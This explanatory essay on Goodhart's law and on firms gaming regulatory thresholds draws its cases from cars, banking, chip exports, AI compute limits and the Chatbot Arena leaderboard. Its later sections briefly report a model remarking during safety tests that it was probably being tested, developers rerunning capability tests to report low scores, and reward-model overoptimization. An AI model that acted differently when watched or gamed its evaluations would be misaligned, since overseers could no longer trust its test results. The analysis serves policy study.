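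Ito and Sallee also examined a later incentive for cars that beat a target by enough. A maker could qualify by improving a car's fuel economy, adding weight, or both. They estimated the cost of the distortion by comparing models from before and after the incentive. Extra weight makes a car more dangerous to whoever it hits, and in their draft, they valued this harm at $1,500 per altered car, or $700 million a year across the Japanese market, which implies that makers altered around 470,000 of the cars they sold each year.

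Makers could do this within the rules, without falsifying results the way some carmakers did in emissions tests. The weight classes were presumably meant to make allowance for cars that were heavy for other reasons, such as seating eight people. A car made heavier just to change class gets the same allowance without such a reason, and the standard fails to produce the intended fuel saving.

### Cash deposits below $10,000

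American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, under rules that go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. They must add together the cash they know one customer has brought in on the same day. A drug dealer with $28,000 could avoid a report by making three deposits of about $9,300 on different days or at different banks.

In 1986 Congress made the splitting itself an offence, known as structuring. Anyone who divides a transaction to prevent the report commits a crime, even if the money is clean and each deposit would be lawful on its own. Staying just below the threshold also became riskier because a run of $9,500 deposits is a recognised warning sign, and banks have to report suspicious patterns at much lower amounts.

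An offence that depends on the defendant's purpose is hard to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four because prosecutors had not shown that he knew structuring (splitting up transactions to avoid a bank report) was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months, but prosecutors still had to show that a defendant meant to prevent a report.

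The wider offence also caught people who were not concealing any other crime. Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, kept her deposits below $10,000 because she had heard that it saved the bank paperwork. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized almost $33,000 from her account. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and the government eventually returned the money. The Treasury's inspector general for tax later examined a sample of structuring cases and found that most involved legally earned money. In 2019 Congress restricted the agency to seizing money that came from an illegal source or that someone had structured to conceal another crime.

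The restriction brings the law closer to the test of purpose. Congress wanted the reports to find criminal money, and a restaurant owner who avoids a form does not frustrate that aim the way a drug dealer does. But their deposits look the same to an investigator reading a bank statement.

### Chips redesigned to fit the export rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the chips that developers use to train AI models. Under its main test, a chip needed a licence if it reached a processing score of 4,800 (trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The transfer speed mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

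Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit, on processing power, and was exactly at the second, on link speed. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower link. It did so openly, saying the new chip met the government's test. It later offered the H800, a version of the more powerful H100.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Position when released |
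|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Released before the rule, which then covered it |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Outside the 2022 rule because of its link |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Covered |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Outside the 2022 rule because of its link |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the 2023 rule's limits |

The test covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to fail just one, and it chose the one that mattered less to its customers. The H800 was still good enough to train a leading model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of them for its V3 model in 2024.

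In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. Chips with lower scores could also need one, depending on their performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres). The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. The new rule covered the A800 and H800.

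Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, or 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the rule began to cover chips of its density. The rule no longer counted link speed, so the H20 had the full 900 gigabytes per second. It could also read its memory faster than the H100 could. The rule did not measure memory speed, which helps when running a finished model.

Whether this was creative compliance depends on what the department wanted. The A800 and H800 largely defeated the rule if its purpose was to hold back Chinese AI. But if the department also wanted American companies to keep selling China chips that fell below a stated level, Nvidia acted as intended. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, favoured the first reading in December 2023, when she warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work, she would control it the very next day. In April 2025 the government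 imposed a licence requirement on the H20. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use, but in July the government told the company that it would grant licences.

### Outgrowing a threshold

A product can also fall below a threshold because technology has changed what the threshold measures. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. Its heavier duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

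Legislators used computing power as a stand-in for dangerous ability, which is harder to measure. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

The figure appears to count the same things as the law. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed the threshold. If any do, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law's duty to publish a report with each new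 frontier model would not cover its models below the threshold, however capable they are.

None of this shows that Anthropic kept its models small to escape the law. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same computing power whether or not a law limits it. The trend also began before SB 53 passed in September 2025. By early March 2025, Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5, released that August, than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to the research group Epoch AI, applying OpenAI's new methods of later-stage training to a model as large as GPT-4.5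 would have taken too much time or too much of the computing power OpenAI needed for experiments. These technical reasons are enough to explain the trend, though the dates don't rule out a legal motive, since President Biden's 2023 executive order had already used the figure of 10^26.

If developers were gaming the threshold, their models should cluster just below it, at about 9 × 10^25, whereas models that had outgrown it should be scattered over a wide range. Anthropic's statement that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26 fits the second pattern better. Outsiders cannot check this properly because developers rarely publish their compute figures, and according to Kaplan, public estimates for Claude have usually been too high.

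The two problems need different remedies. A ban on avoidance does not affect a developer that was not trying to avoid anything, so an outgrown threshold has to be revised. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the law as passed, a state department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might need further legislation one day. The finding does not mention models that drop below the threshold while still at the frontier.

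A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks puts the proposed threshold about 100 times below leading models. By Kaplan's account, most of the year's Claude models were less than ten times above it. Sacks may still be right about the burden, since a threshold low enough to cover an efficient frontier model will also cover many ordinary ones.

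Another option is to measure something closer to ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each developer commit to common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Perplexity falls as models improve, even if the improvement comes from better algorithms. But it doesn't reflect later gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so a developer could stop the first stage at the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider the measure gameable, though less so than a promise to write a satisfactory safety case (an argued demonstration that a model is safe), because perplexity is at least a concrete number.

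### Simulated firms and clearer rules

If precise lines attract this behaviour, making rules clearer could make it worse. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) explores this with a computer simulation of rules written so that software can check compliance. Each simulated market had 80 firms, a regulator and consumers, and ran for 240 periods. In every period, each firm picked one of seven strategies, from exceeding the standard to openly breaking it. The firms learned by trial and error which strategies paid, and sometimes copied profitable rivals.

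The study's measure of clustering is the share of firms just inside the limit. If *θ* is the highest risk the rule allows and *r* is the risk a firm actually runs, the firm counts as clustered when

0 ≤ *θ* − *r* ≤ 0.045

The limit started at 0.58, so a firm with a risk of 0.55 counted as just inside it and one with a risk of 0.40 did not. Firms' conduct was measured separately from the reading that the regulator sees, because a clearer rule makes that reading more accurate, and firms could then appear to gather just inside the limit when none had changed its conduct.

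He compared five regimes, with 30 runs of each. The results are averages over the last 30% of each run, and harm is on an arbitrary scale.

| Regime | What the regulator does | Clustering | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | Never changes an unclear rule | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | Never changes a precise rule | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Clear and adaptive | Adjusts the limit and audit rate after seeing harm or clustering | 0.409 | 0.194 |
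| Learning regulator | Finds its own adjustments by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 |
| Anti-gaming | Adapts, varies its audits at random and checks outcomes | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Clear rules increased both clustering and harm. Adjusting the limit reduced harm slightly but hardly affected clustering, because firms searched for the new limit. The learning regulator did better but changed the rules far more often, which real firms would have found expensive.

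The anti-gaming regime had the same expected number of audits as its budget would otherwise have allowed. Most of its advantage came from the outcome check, which sent a firm for review when signs of harm appeared, even if the firm was within the limit. In a smaller set of runs, removing that check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element in the audits raised it only to 0.179. When a regulator with neither feature increased the chance of an audit from 12% to 16%, harm was still 0.196. In this model, a check on outcomes reduced harm by much more than extra audits did.

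These firms are simulated, and He chose the parameters instead of estimating them from any industry. Some results follow closely from those choices. In the model, for instance, clear rules help firms adjust faster and copy each other more. When He made the regulator's readings more accurate but left out those other effects, clustering was 0.376, compared with 0.413 when all of them operated. The simulation shows that gaming of this kind could arise from plausible behaviour, but it cannot measure how much gaming there is.

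The vague rule also did as well as the most elaborate regime, but the model leaves out courts and differences in legal advice, where much of the harm from vagueness would appear.

### Remedies and the cost to honest firms

Changing a requirement gradually, instead of all at once at a threshold, removes most of the reward for a small adjustment. If Japan had spread the drop in its fuel-economy target from 16.0 to 13.0 km per litre evenly over 250 kg, adding 16 kg to a car would have lowered its target by about 0.2 km per litre instead of 3. Honest firms would lose little certainty because they could still calculate what the rule requires. But a gradual target still rewards weight, so makers may add a little to every car, and there would be no bunching at a threshold to reveal it. Many duties cannot change gradually, since a bank either files a report or does not, but a law can start with light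 duties and add heavier ones at higher levels.

Adding criteria makes a rule harder to avoid only if meeting any one of them is enough for the rule to apply. The 2022 chip rule required two conditions together, so designers could avoid it by staying outside either one. Each alternative added in the 2023 rule removed a way to avoid it. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists a company's valuation, capital, research spending, revenue and staff alongside the 10^26 figure, and adds a separate test of capability. A developer would find it hard to stay below all of these thresholds at once. However, a broad list of alternatives also covers firms that pose little danger.

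California may go further and require all AI companies to meet baseline standards, following recommendations set out in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies could not avoid such standards by staying below a threshold, but the smallest developers would then have to pay for testing that legislators had previously spared them.

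Outcome checks apply whichever side of a threshold a firm is on, so they also catch a product that has outgrown its threshold. They work best where harm is frequent and visible. In He's simulation, the regulator received a noisy and partly delayed signal of harm in a market where harm was always occurring, whereas laws on frontier AI mostly concern disasters that have not happened yet. Reports of near misses could substitute for that signal if developers submit them. An outcome check is also harder on honest firms than a fixed limit, because a firm can follow every instruction and still face a review.

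Anti-avoidance rules deal with gaming most directly, but they also create the most uncertainty. The structuring law let investigators treat a careful restaurant owner like a money launderer, and Raimondo's warning meant that a chip designer could not know whether a product that was legal when designed would still be legal when it was ready to ship. Vague wording in a company's own promise causes similar problems, as a dispute over OpenAI's safety framework has shown.

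Under Britain's general anti-abuse rule for tax, in force since 2013, the tax authority can cancel the benefit of an arrangement only if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action, and it must first ask an independent panel for an opinion. That protects ordinary planning but lets some doubtful schemes through. A regulator can also tell firms in advance whether a plan is acceptable. McBarnet and Whelan warned that firms press for detailed guidance, which then hardens into new rules. For example, if the regulator tells one seller that two small drums a week are acceptable, other sellers will soon offer two a week.

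## Goodhart's law and the gaming of tests

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people chose it to measure once they use it as a target. A firm can change its product to suit a rule, as a Japanese carmaker did when it added 16 kg to a car to qualify for an easier fuel target. It can also raise a score without changing what the score is meant to measure.

The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, proposed the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had noticed that spending and prices rose and fell with the amount of money in the economy, and several hoped to steer them by controlling one measure of money. Goodhart wrote that any such pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, cites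 Andersen (1985), who found that in each of a range of developed economies, the measure of money that the authorities targeted behaved differently from the measures they did not target. General economic turmoil would not explain that difference, since it should have affected all the measures.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that the psychologist Donald Campbell arguably had the idea first. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a social statistic for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. Around 1970, a school programme in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test, so the scores showed little about what the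 pupils had learned, and the time spent on those answers was taken from other teaching.

### Four ways a score can mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant divide such failures into four variants. Suppose a trade association scores chemical sellers on how well they check their buyers.

| Variant | Why the score misleads | Example | Needs an adaptive actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains error, so high scores are partly luck | The top seller happened to get a lenient inspector | No |
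| Extremal | A pattern that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes | A 20-minute check is more thorough than a five-minute one, but a seller who takes three hours has a broken computer | No |
| Causal | Raising the score leaves quality alone, although the two used to go together | Careful sellers write long manuals, so the association sends every seller a long manual | No |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the score | The association counts refused orders, so a seller invents suspicious buyers and refuses them | Yes |

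The regressional variant arises whenever a measure is imprecise. In the simplest model, a seller's score is its true quality plus a random error. Suppose the true quality of 100 sellers averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them lie between 40 and 60. The inspectors' errors average zero and also have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 100 scores will then average about 85, but the seller who receives it will have a true quality of only about 68, with luck accounting for the other 17 points. If the association inspected that seller again, it would probably find a score near 68 and might wrongly conclude that the seller had grown lazy after winning.

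Nobody cheated, and the association can correct for the error if it knows how large the error usually is. Here, half the variation in scores comes from luck, so the best estimate of a seller's quality is halfway between its score and the average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat because it can be corrected this way. The correction is right on average, but it doesn't show which sellers were lucky.

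Averaging more inspections does not help with the other variants. The association can guard against the extremal kind by setting a pass mark within the range it has studied instead of rewarding the longest checks. It could expose the causal mistake by sending manuals to half the sellers and seeing whether their checks improve.

The seller who invents buyers is harder to deal with because it will also adapt to the remedy. In a similar story, probably a legend, the British in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. An adaptive actor can also deliberately cause one of the other failures. For example, a seller could ask for repeated inspections and publish only the luckiest score.

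### Rewards that draw effort away from other work

Strong rewards can do harm even if the measure is exact. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. The model shows when paying teachers by test results would lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover, as critics of such pay had argued.

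Take a compliance officer at a chemical seller who processes buyers' files, which the employer can count, and telephones doubtful buyers, which it cannot. If the officer does not mind risk, the best bonus for an extra hour on files is

*a* = *B*₁ − *dB*₂

where *B*₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on files, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on calls, and *d* is the time the officer takes from calls for each extra hour on files. Suppose an hour on files is worth £30, an hour on calls is worth £50, and each extra hour on files takes 0.4 hours from calls. The best bonus is then £30 − £20, or £10 an hour. If each hour on files took 0.6 hours from calls, the best bonus would be zero. The bonus can also exceed £30 if the tasks help each other, for instance because a well-kept file makes it quicker to find the buyers worth calling.

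Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in a more extreme case. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and careless work is worthless. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and to divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed would make the builder attend only to speed. This could explain why contracts for home renovation rarely reward punctuality, while those for commercial buildings, whose quality is easier to specify and check, often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another explanation, that homeowners often change their plans, which would void any deadline.

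The result depends on workers being willing to do good work without a bonus. If they are not, weak rewards lead to little effort on any task. An employer can sometimes avoid the choice by splitting the job, paying one person a bonus for files and another a fixed salary for calls.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by installing software that could recognise them. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a set sequence of speeds. According to a notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency in September 2015, the software detected this routine from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It kept the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen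 oxides, which harm the lungs. The notice covered about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States, and Volkswagen soon admitted that some 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board. In their 2014 study, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update before it confessed. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties there.

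Three cars are too few to estimate how many manufacturers cheated, but comparing each car's emissions in the laboratory and on the road was enough to raise suspicion. Volkswagen was evading the rules, but more frequent laboratory tests would not have exposed it, because the cars would have passed every time.

### Laboratory and road fuel use in Europe

European carmakers also lowered their cars' official fuel consumption in ways the rules did not clearly forbid. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official ratings with the fuel drivers used on the road. According to their 2019 draft, the data came from a Dutch company that supplies fuel cards, mostly to people with company cars. Drivers entered their odometer reading each time they filled up. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000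 drivers between 2004 and 2015.

Cars from around 1998, the earliest models in the data, used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. For models released in 2014 the gap was almost 55%, so a car with an official rating of 3.8 litres per 100 km would typically use 5.9. Most of the rise came after 2007, when the EU announced limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's cars. If makers had not changed their cars, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle. Several countries also began to tax cars according to the same rating.

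The carmakers paid the laboratories that tested their cars. They could tape over the seams in the bodywork, remove the side mirrors, overinflate the tyres and leave out optional equipment. They could also tune an engine to do well at the speeds used in the test. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy after the policy began was false.

Company-car drivers may drive differently from other people, especially when an employer pays for the fuel, but this would explain the growth of the gap only if the difference had grown too. The rise also remains after adjusting for the car's model and age, the season and the distance driven. The causal claim is less certain than the gap, because the EU's limits affected all makers at about the same time. The researchers therefore had no unaffected group for comparison and relied largely on timing.

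Reynaert and Sallee simulated how gaming fuel-consumption tests affects buyers in the European car market. In their main case, a rule requires a 5% cut in average fuel consumption, and carmakers meet it entirely by gaming the test. Buyers who believe the false ratings choose the wrong cars, which costs them about €17 per household. But carmakers avoid the expense of real compliance and pass on part of the saving through lower prices, worth €232 per household, so buyers gain €215 overall. Without a rule to avoid, carmakers have no such saving to pass on, and false ratings leave buyers €24 worse off.

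In the main case, gaming makes average fuel consumption 6.3% higher than honest compliance would, because the promised cut does not happen and buyers also shift towards cars that use more fuel. Many of the people harmed by the extra emissions live outside Europe or have not been born yet. Buyers do not always gain from the gaming. They lose €375 per household if better engines would have saved them more in fuel than they added to the price.

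In the simulation, gaming also spreads through competition. With the rule in place, a maker that games while all others are honest increases its profit by 38%, while a single honest maker among cheats loses 16% of its profit. Even if the honest firm would prefer accurate ratings for everyone, it faces the same problem as the careful AI developer with a careless rival. Reynaert and Sallee see a warning in this for international climate negotiations, which rely on countries' voluntary pledges to cut emissions on paper.

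### Banks that estimate their own risk

Europe's carmakers had to send their cars to an outside laboratory, but large banks could calculate their own capital requirements under Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation that Germany introduced in 2007. Capital is the shareholders' money that banks must use to fund part of their lending, and it absorbs losses if borrowers default. The older rules generally required the same proportion of capital for every unsecured company loan. Under Basel II, banks with approved models could hold less capital against loans that the models rated as safe.

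*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used the central bank's register of large loans to check the models. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 chose the new approach. Supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans, which took years, so the same bank had some loans under the new approach and others under the old one. The bank estimated the probability of default for both, but the estimate affected capital only under the new approach.

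This made it possible to compare two banks that lent to the same company in the same year, when only one had moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimates under the new approach, which affected capital requirements, were 22% to 29% lower. If one bank put the chance at 0.38%, the median in the data, the bank using the new approach would put it at about 0.27% to 0.30%. The lower estimates reduced the capital requirement by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%.

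The recession of 2009 probably does not explain why the banks understated the risk of default, because their estimates for loans under the old approach did not have this bias. The understatement was also larger at banks that were short of capital and for safer borrowers, where a small change in the estimate reduced required capital the most. The banks charged higher interest on loans under the new approach, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if the calculation had used actual default rates.

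Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing customers when a loan moved to the new approach, and the understatement was worse for loans they made after the reform. A model has many parameters, and a bank can choose among defensible settings without falsifying anything. The understatement was also greater under the version of the approach that let banks estimate more inputs. Supervisors had examined every model beforehand, but this evidently did not remove the incentive to choose favourable settings.

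The reform was intended to match capital to risk, but it also helped the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Only large banks could afford the new approach, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the old one.

### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

AI developers compete for high rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023. A visitor enters a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate scores, adjusting for each opponent's strength. A high ranking brings press coverage and customers.

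*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had ten between January and March. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain developers knew private testing was an option.

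Choosing the best of many versions exploits the regressional error in the score. To measure this error, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. With a 17-point gap, voters would be expected to prefer the higher-scoring copy only about 52% of the time. But the gain from luck grows with the number of attempts. The researchers gave the lower score a margin of about 21 points either way. If that is the usual 95% range, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 22 points too high on average.

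Real versions differ, so the gain can be larger. Two versions of another model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but their results are hard to reconcile. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20.

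LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test versions privately, that LMArena had published its policy in March 2024, and that the simulated gains came from an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. By its own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points. This is compatible with the larger figure for 27 copies, because more votes make each score more precise. LMArena also argued that the advantage fades as visitors cast fresh votes. If the winning version received another 3,000 votes, an 11-point advantage would fall to about 5.5, though the developer would already have announced its rank by then.

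LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not differ meaningfully. This is true but does not answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes its best result benefits from such meaningless differences. Willison had complained that LMArena's first response on social media avoided the question of selection.

The operator's stronger argument is that private testing helps developers find the version people like best. This benefits users if they receive that version, but in Meta's case they did not. Willison quotes the operator as saying that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. The operator changed its policies and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked well below the customised one.

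Developers can also learn from the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its success rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge. The researchers chose it because its results had a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's. However, a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of question, so the experiment is better evidence that the gains were narrow than that they would carry over to the leaderboard.

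Both sides have interests in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The operator needs the large developers to keep submitting models. The operator has since promised to label a score "provisional" until the score has 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer tested more than ten versions at once, so a developer can avoid the label by testing ten.

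### Repeating a safety test

The leaderboard measures popularity, so the study is not evidence that developers manipulate safety tests. The same arithmetic applies to those tests, except that a developer would prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, because a high score may require it to add safeguards or delay a release.

Suppose a safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on such a test. A model's true ability is 52, and random error in the test has a standard deviation of 5. A single run will score the model below 50 about 34% of the time. If the developer runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 72%. The reported score would be genuine, so a reader could detect the problem only by knowing how many times the developer had run the test. A developer that wants others to trust its result should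 therefore fix the number of runs in advance and publish every score.

Choices made before the test also affect the result. A model may do better with more attempts, better instructions or access to software tools, and a developer that provides none of these will find less danger. As with the banks' models, several settings may be defensible, and the developer knows which one best serves its interests. An outsider who checks only the calculations would miss the effect of that choice.

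The model itself may also behave differently in a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that someone was probably testing it. A model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to cheat. Either way, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

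### When an imperfect measure is better than none

Even a flawed measure can be useful. In the earlier example, the top-scoring chemical seller would have a true quality of about 68, compared with 50 for a seller chosen at random. European cars' fuel consumption on the road fell from about 6.5 litres per 100 km for models released in 2008 to 5.9 for those released in 2014, although some of that improvement might have happened without the rules.

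How strongly Goodhart's law affects a measure depends partly on the kind of error the measure contains. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses scores that consist of true quality plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, as the inspectors' did, the law has only a weak effect. If very large errors are common enough, quality can fall as scores rise among the top scorers. Suppose a clerical mistake adds 100 points to one of the 100 sellers at random. That seller will nearly always come first, and a customer who picks the winner will do no better than chance. A customer who picks at random from the top ten will still usually get a good seller, so the ranking is more reliable when used less aggressively.

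The strength of the incentive also matters. Europe had used the same laboratory test for about a decade before it regulated carbon dioxide. During that decade, sellers had to show customers the ratings, and the gap between road and laboratory results was mostly between 12% and 20%. It grew rapidly only once fines and taxes depended on the result. A measure that has been reliable as information may therefore fail after a regulator attaches a penalty to it.

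Optimizing for a measure can ruin it even when no one is deliberately gaming it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers trained one AI model to imitate a judge's ratings and then adjusted a second model to score well on the imitation. The judge's own ratings of the second model's answers rose at first, then fell as the adjustment continued. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately and warned against applying the results to more capable ones.

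A measure is less dangerous if people can replace it. The EU began to introduce a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and now requires new cars to record their fuel use. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about a fifth more fuel than their new ratings implied, a much smaller gap than in 2014. When a test is replaced, makers must test their cars again and buyers can no longer compare old ratings with new ones. Replacement also takes time, and ten years passed between the announcement of the limits and the new test.

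The alternative to a bad measure is often another measure. In the German data, interest rates predicted defaults better than the banks' official estimates did. A bank loses little by understating a borrower's risk to its supervisor, but it loses income if it charges the borrower too little. Regulators could also return to a cruder rule, such as the same capital requirement for every company loan. This would give banks less to adjust but encourage them to choose the riskiest company loans.

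Having no measure is sometimes safer than having a weak one, because people may be more careful when they know they lack information. American buyers who wanted a clean car chose Volkswagen diesels partly because the cars had passed the emissions test. Likewise, a weak test for a dangerous ability lets an AI developer claim to have shown that its model lacks that ability, and the developer may then release a model it would have held back without the test.

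## Rewriting the commitment

A developer that dislikes a safety test result can look for an easier test or change what it promised to do about the result. AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks, and all twelve that had published one by the end of 2025 kept the right to revise it.

Some revisions correct mistakes, while others happen because a promise that was worth making is no longer worth keeping. Economists call this second problem time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will not build flood defences there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the defences after all. People who foresee this ignore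 the announcement, and the government ends up paying to protect houses it never wanted, even though it meant well and learned nothing new.

Suppose an AI developer promises to stop training for a year if its model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The promise earns £30 million a year in goodwill from customers and recruits. Stopping would cost £200 million, and the developer thinks there is a one in ten chance each year that it will have to. The expected cost is therefore £20 million a year, so the promise is worth making. Once the model crosses the threshold, stopping costs the full £200 million, while ignoring the promise would cost £90 million in lost reputation if the breach came to light. Publishing a new policy without the promise might cost only £40 million, because the developer can give its reasons and has not broken its word. The developer will therefore rewrite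 the policy, and customers who had foreseen this would not have given it £30 million of goodwill.

A developer may also drop a promise because it has learned that the promise was unwise. Outsiders find this hard to distinguish from dropping a promise to avoid the burden of keeping it, since in both cases the developer gives up the promise just as that burden approaches.

### Breach, escape and revision

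An escape clause lets a party drop a commitment under stated conditions, such as a rival going ahead without it. A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the author does not identify when describing the revision. The chemical seller that pledged to check orders above 5 kg could depart from its pledge in four ways.

| Departure | What the seller does | What an outsider needs to notice it |
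|---|---|---|
| Breach | Ships 10 kg unchecked while the level is still 5 kg | Evidence of the seller's conduct |
| Use of an escape clause | Stops checking because a rival does not check, as the pledge allows | The seller's notice, and evidence about the rival |
| Announced revision | Raises the level to 25 kg and tells customers | The announcement |
| Silent revision | Raises the level to 25 kg in a new edition that it advertises as "clearer" | Both editions, compared line by line |

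Neither kind of revision breaks the pledge, so an auditor who compared the seller's conduct with the current text would find full compliance. The seller may not intend to deceive anyone, since whoever wrote the advertisement could have overlooked the new level.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

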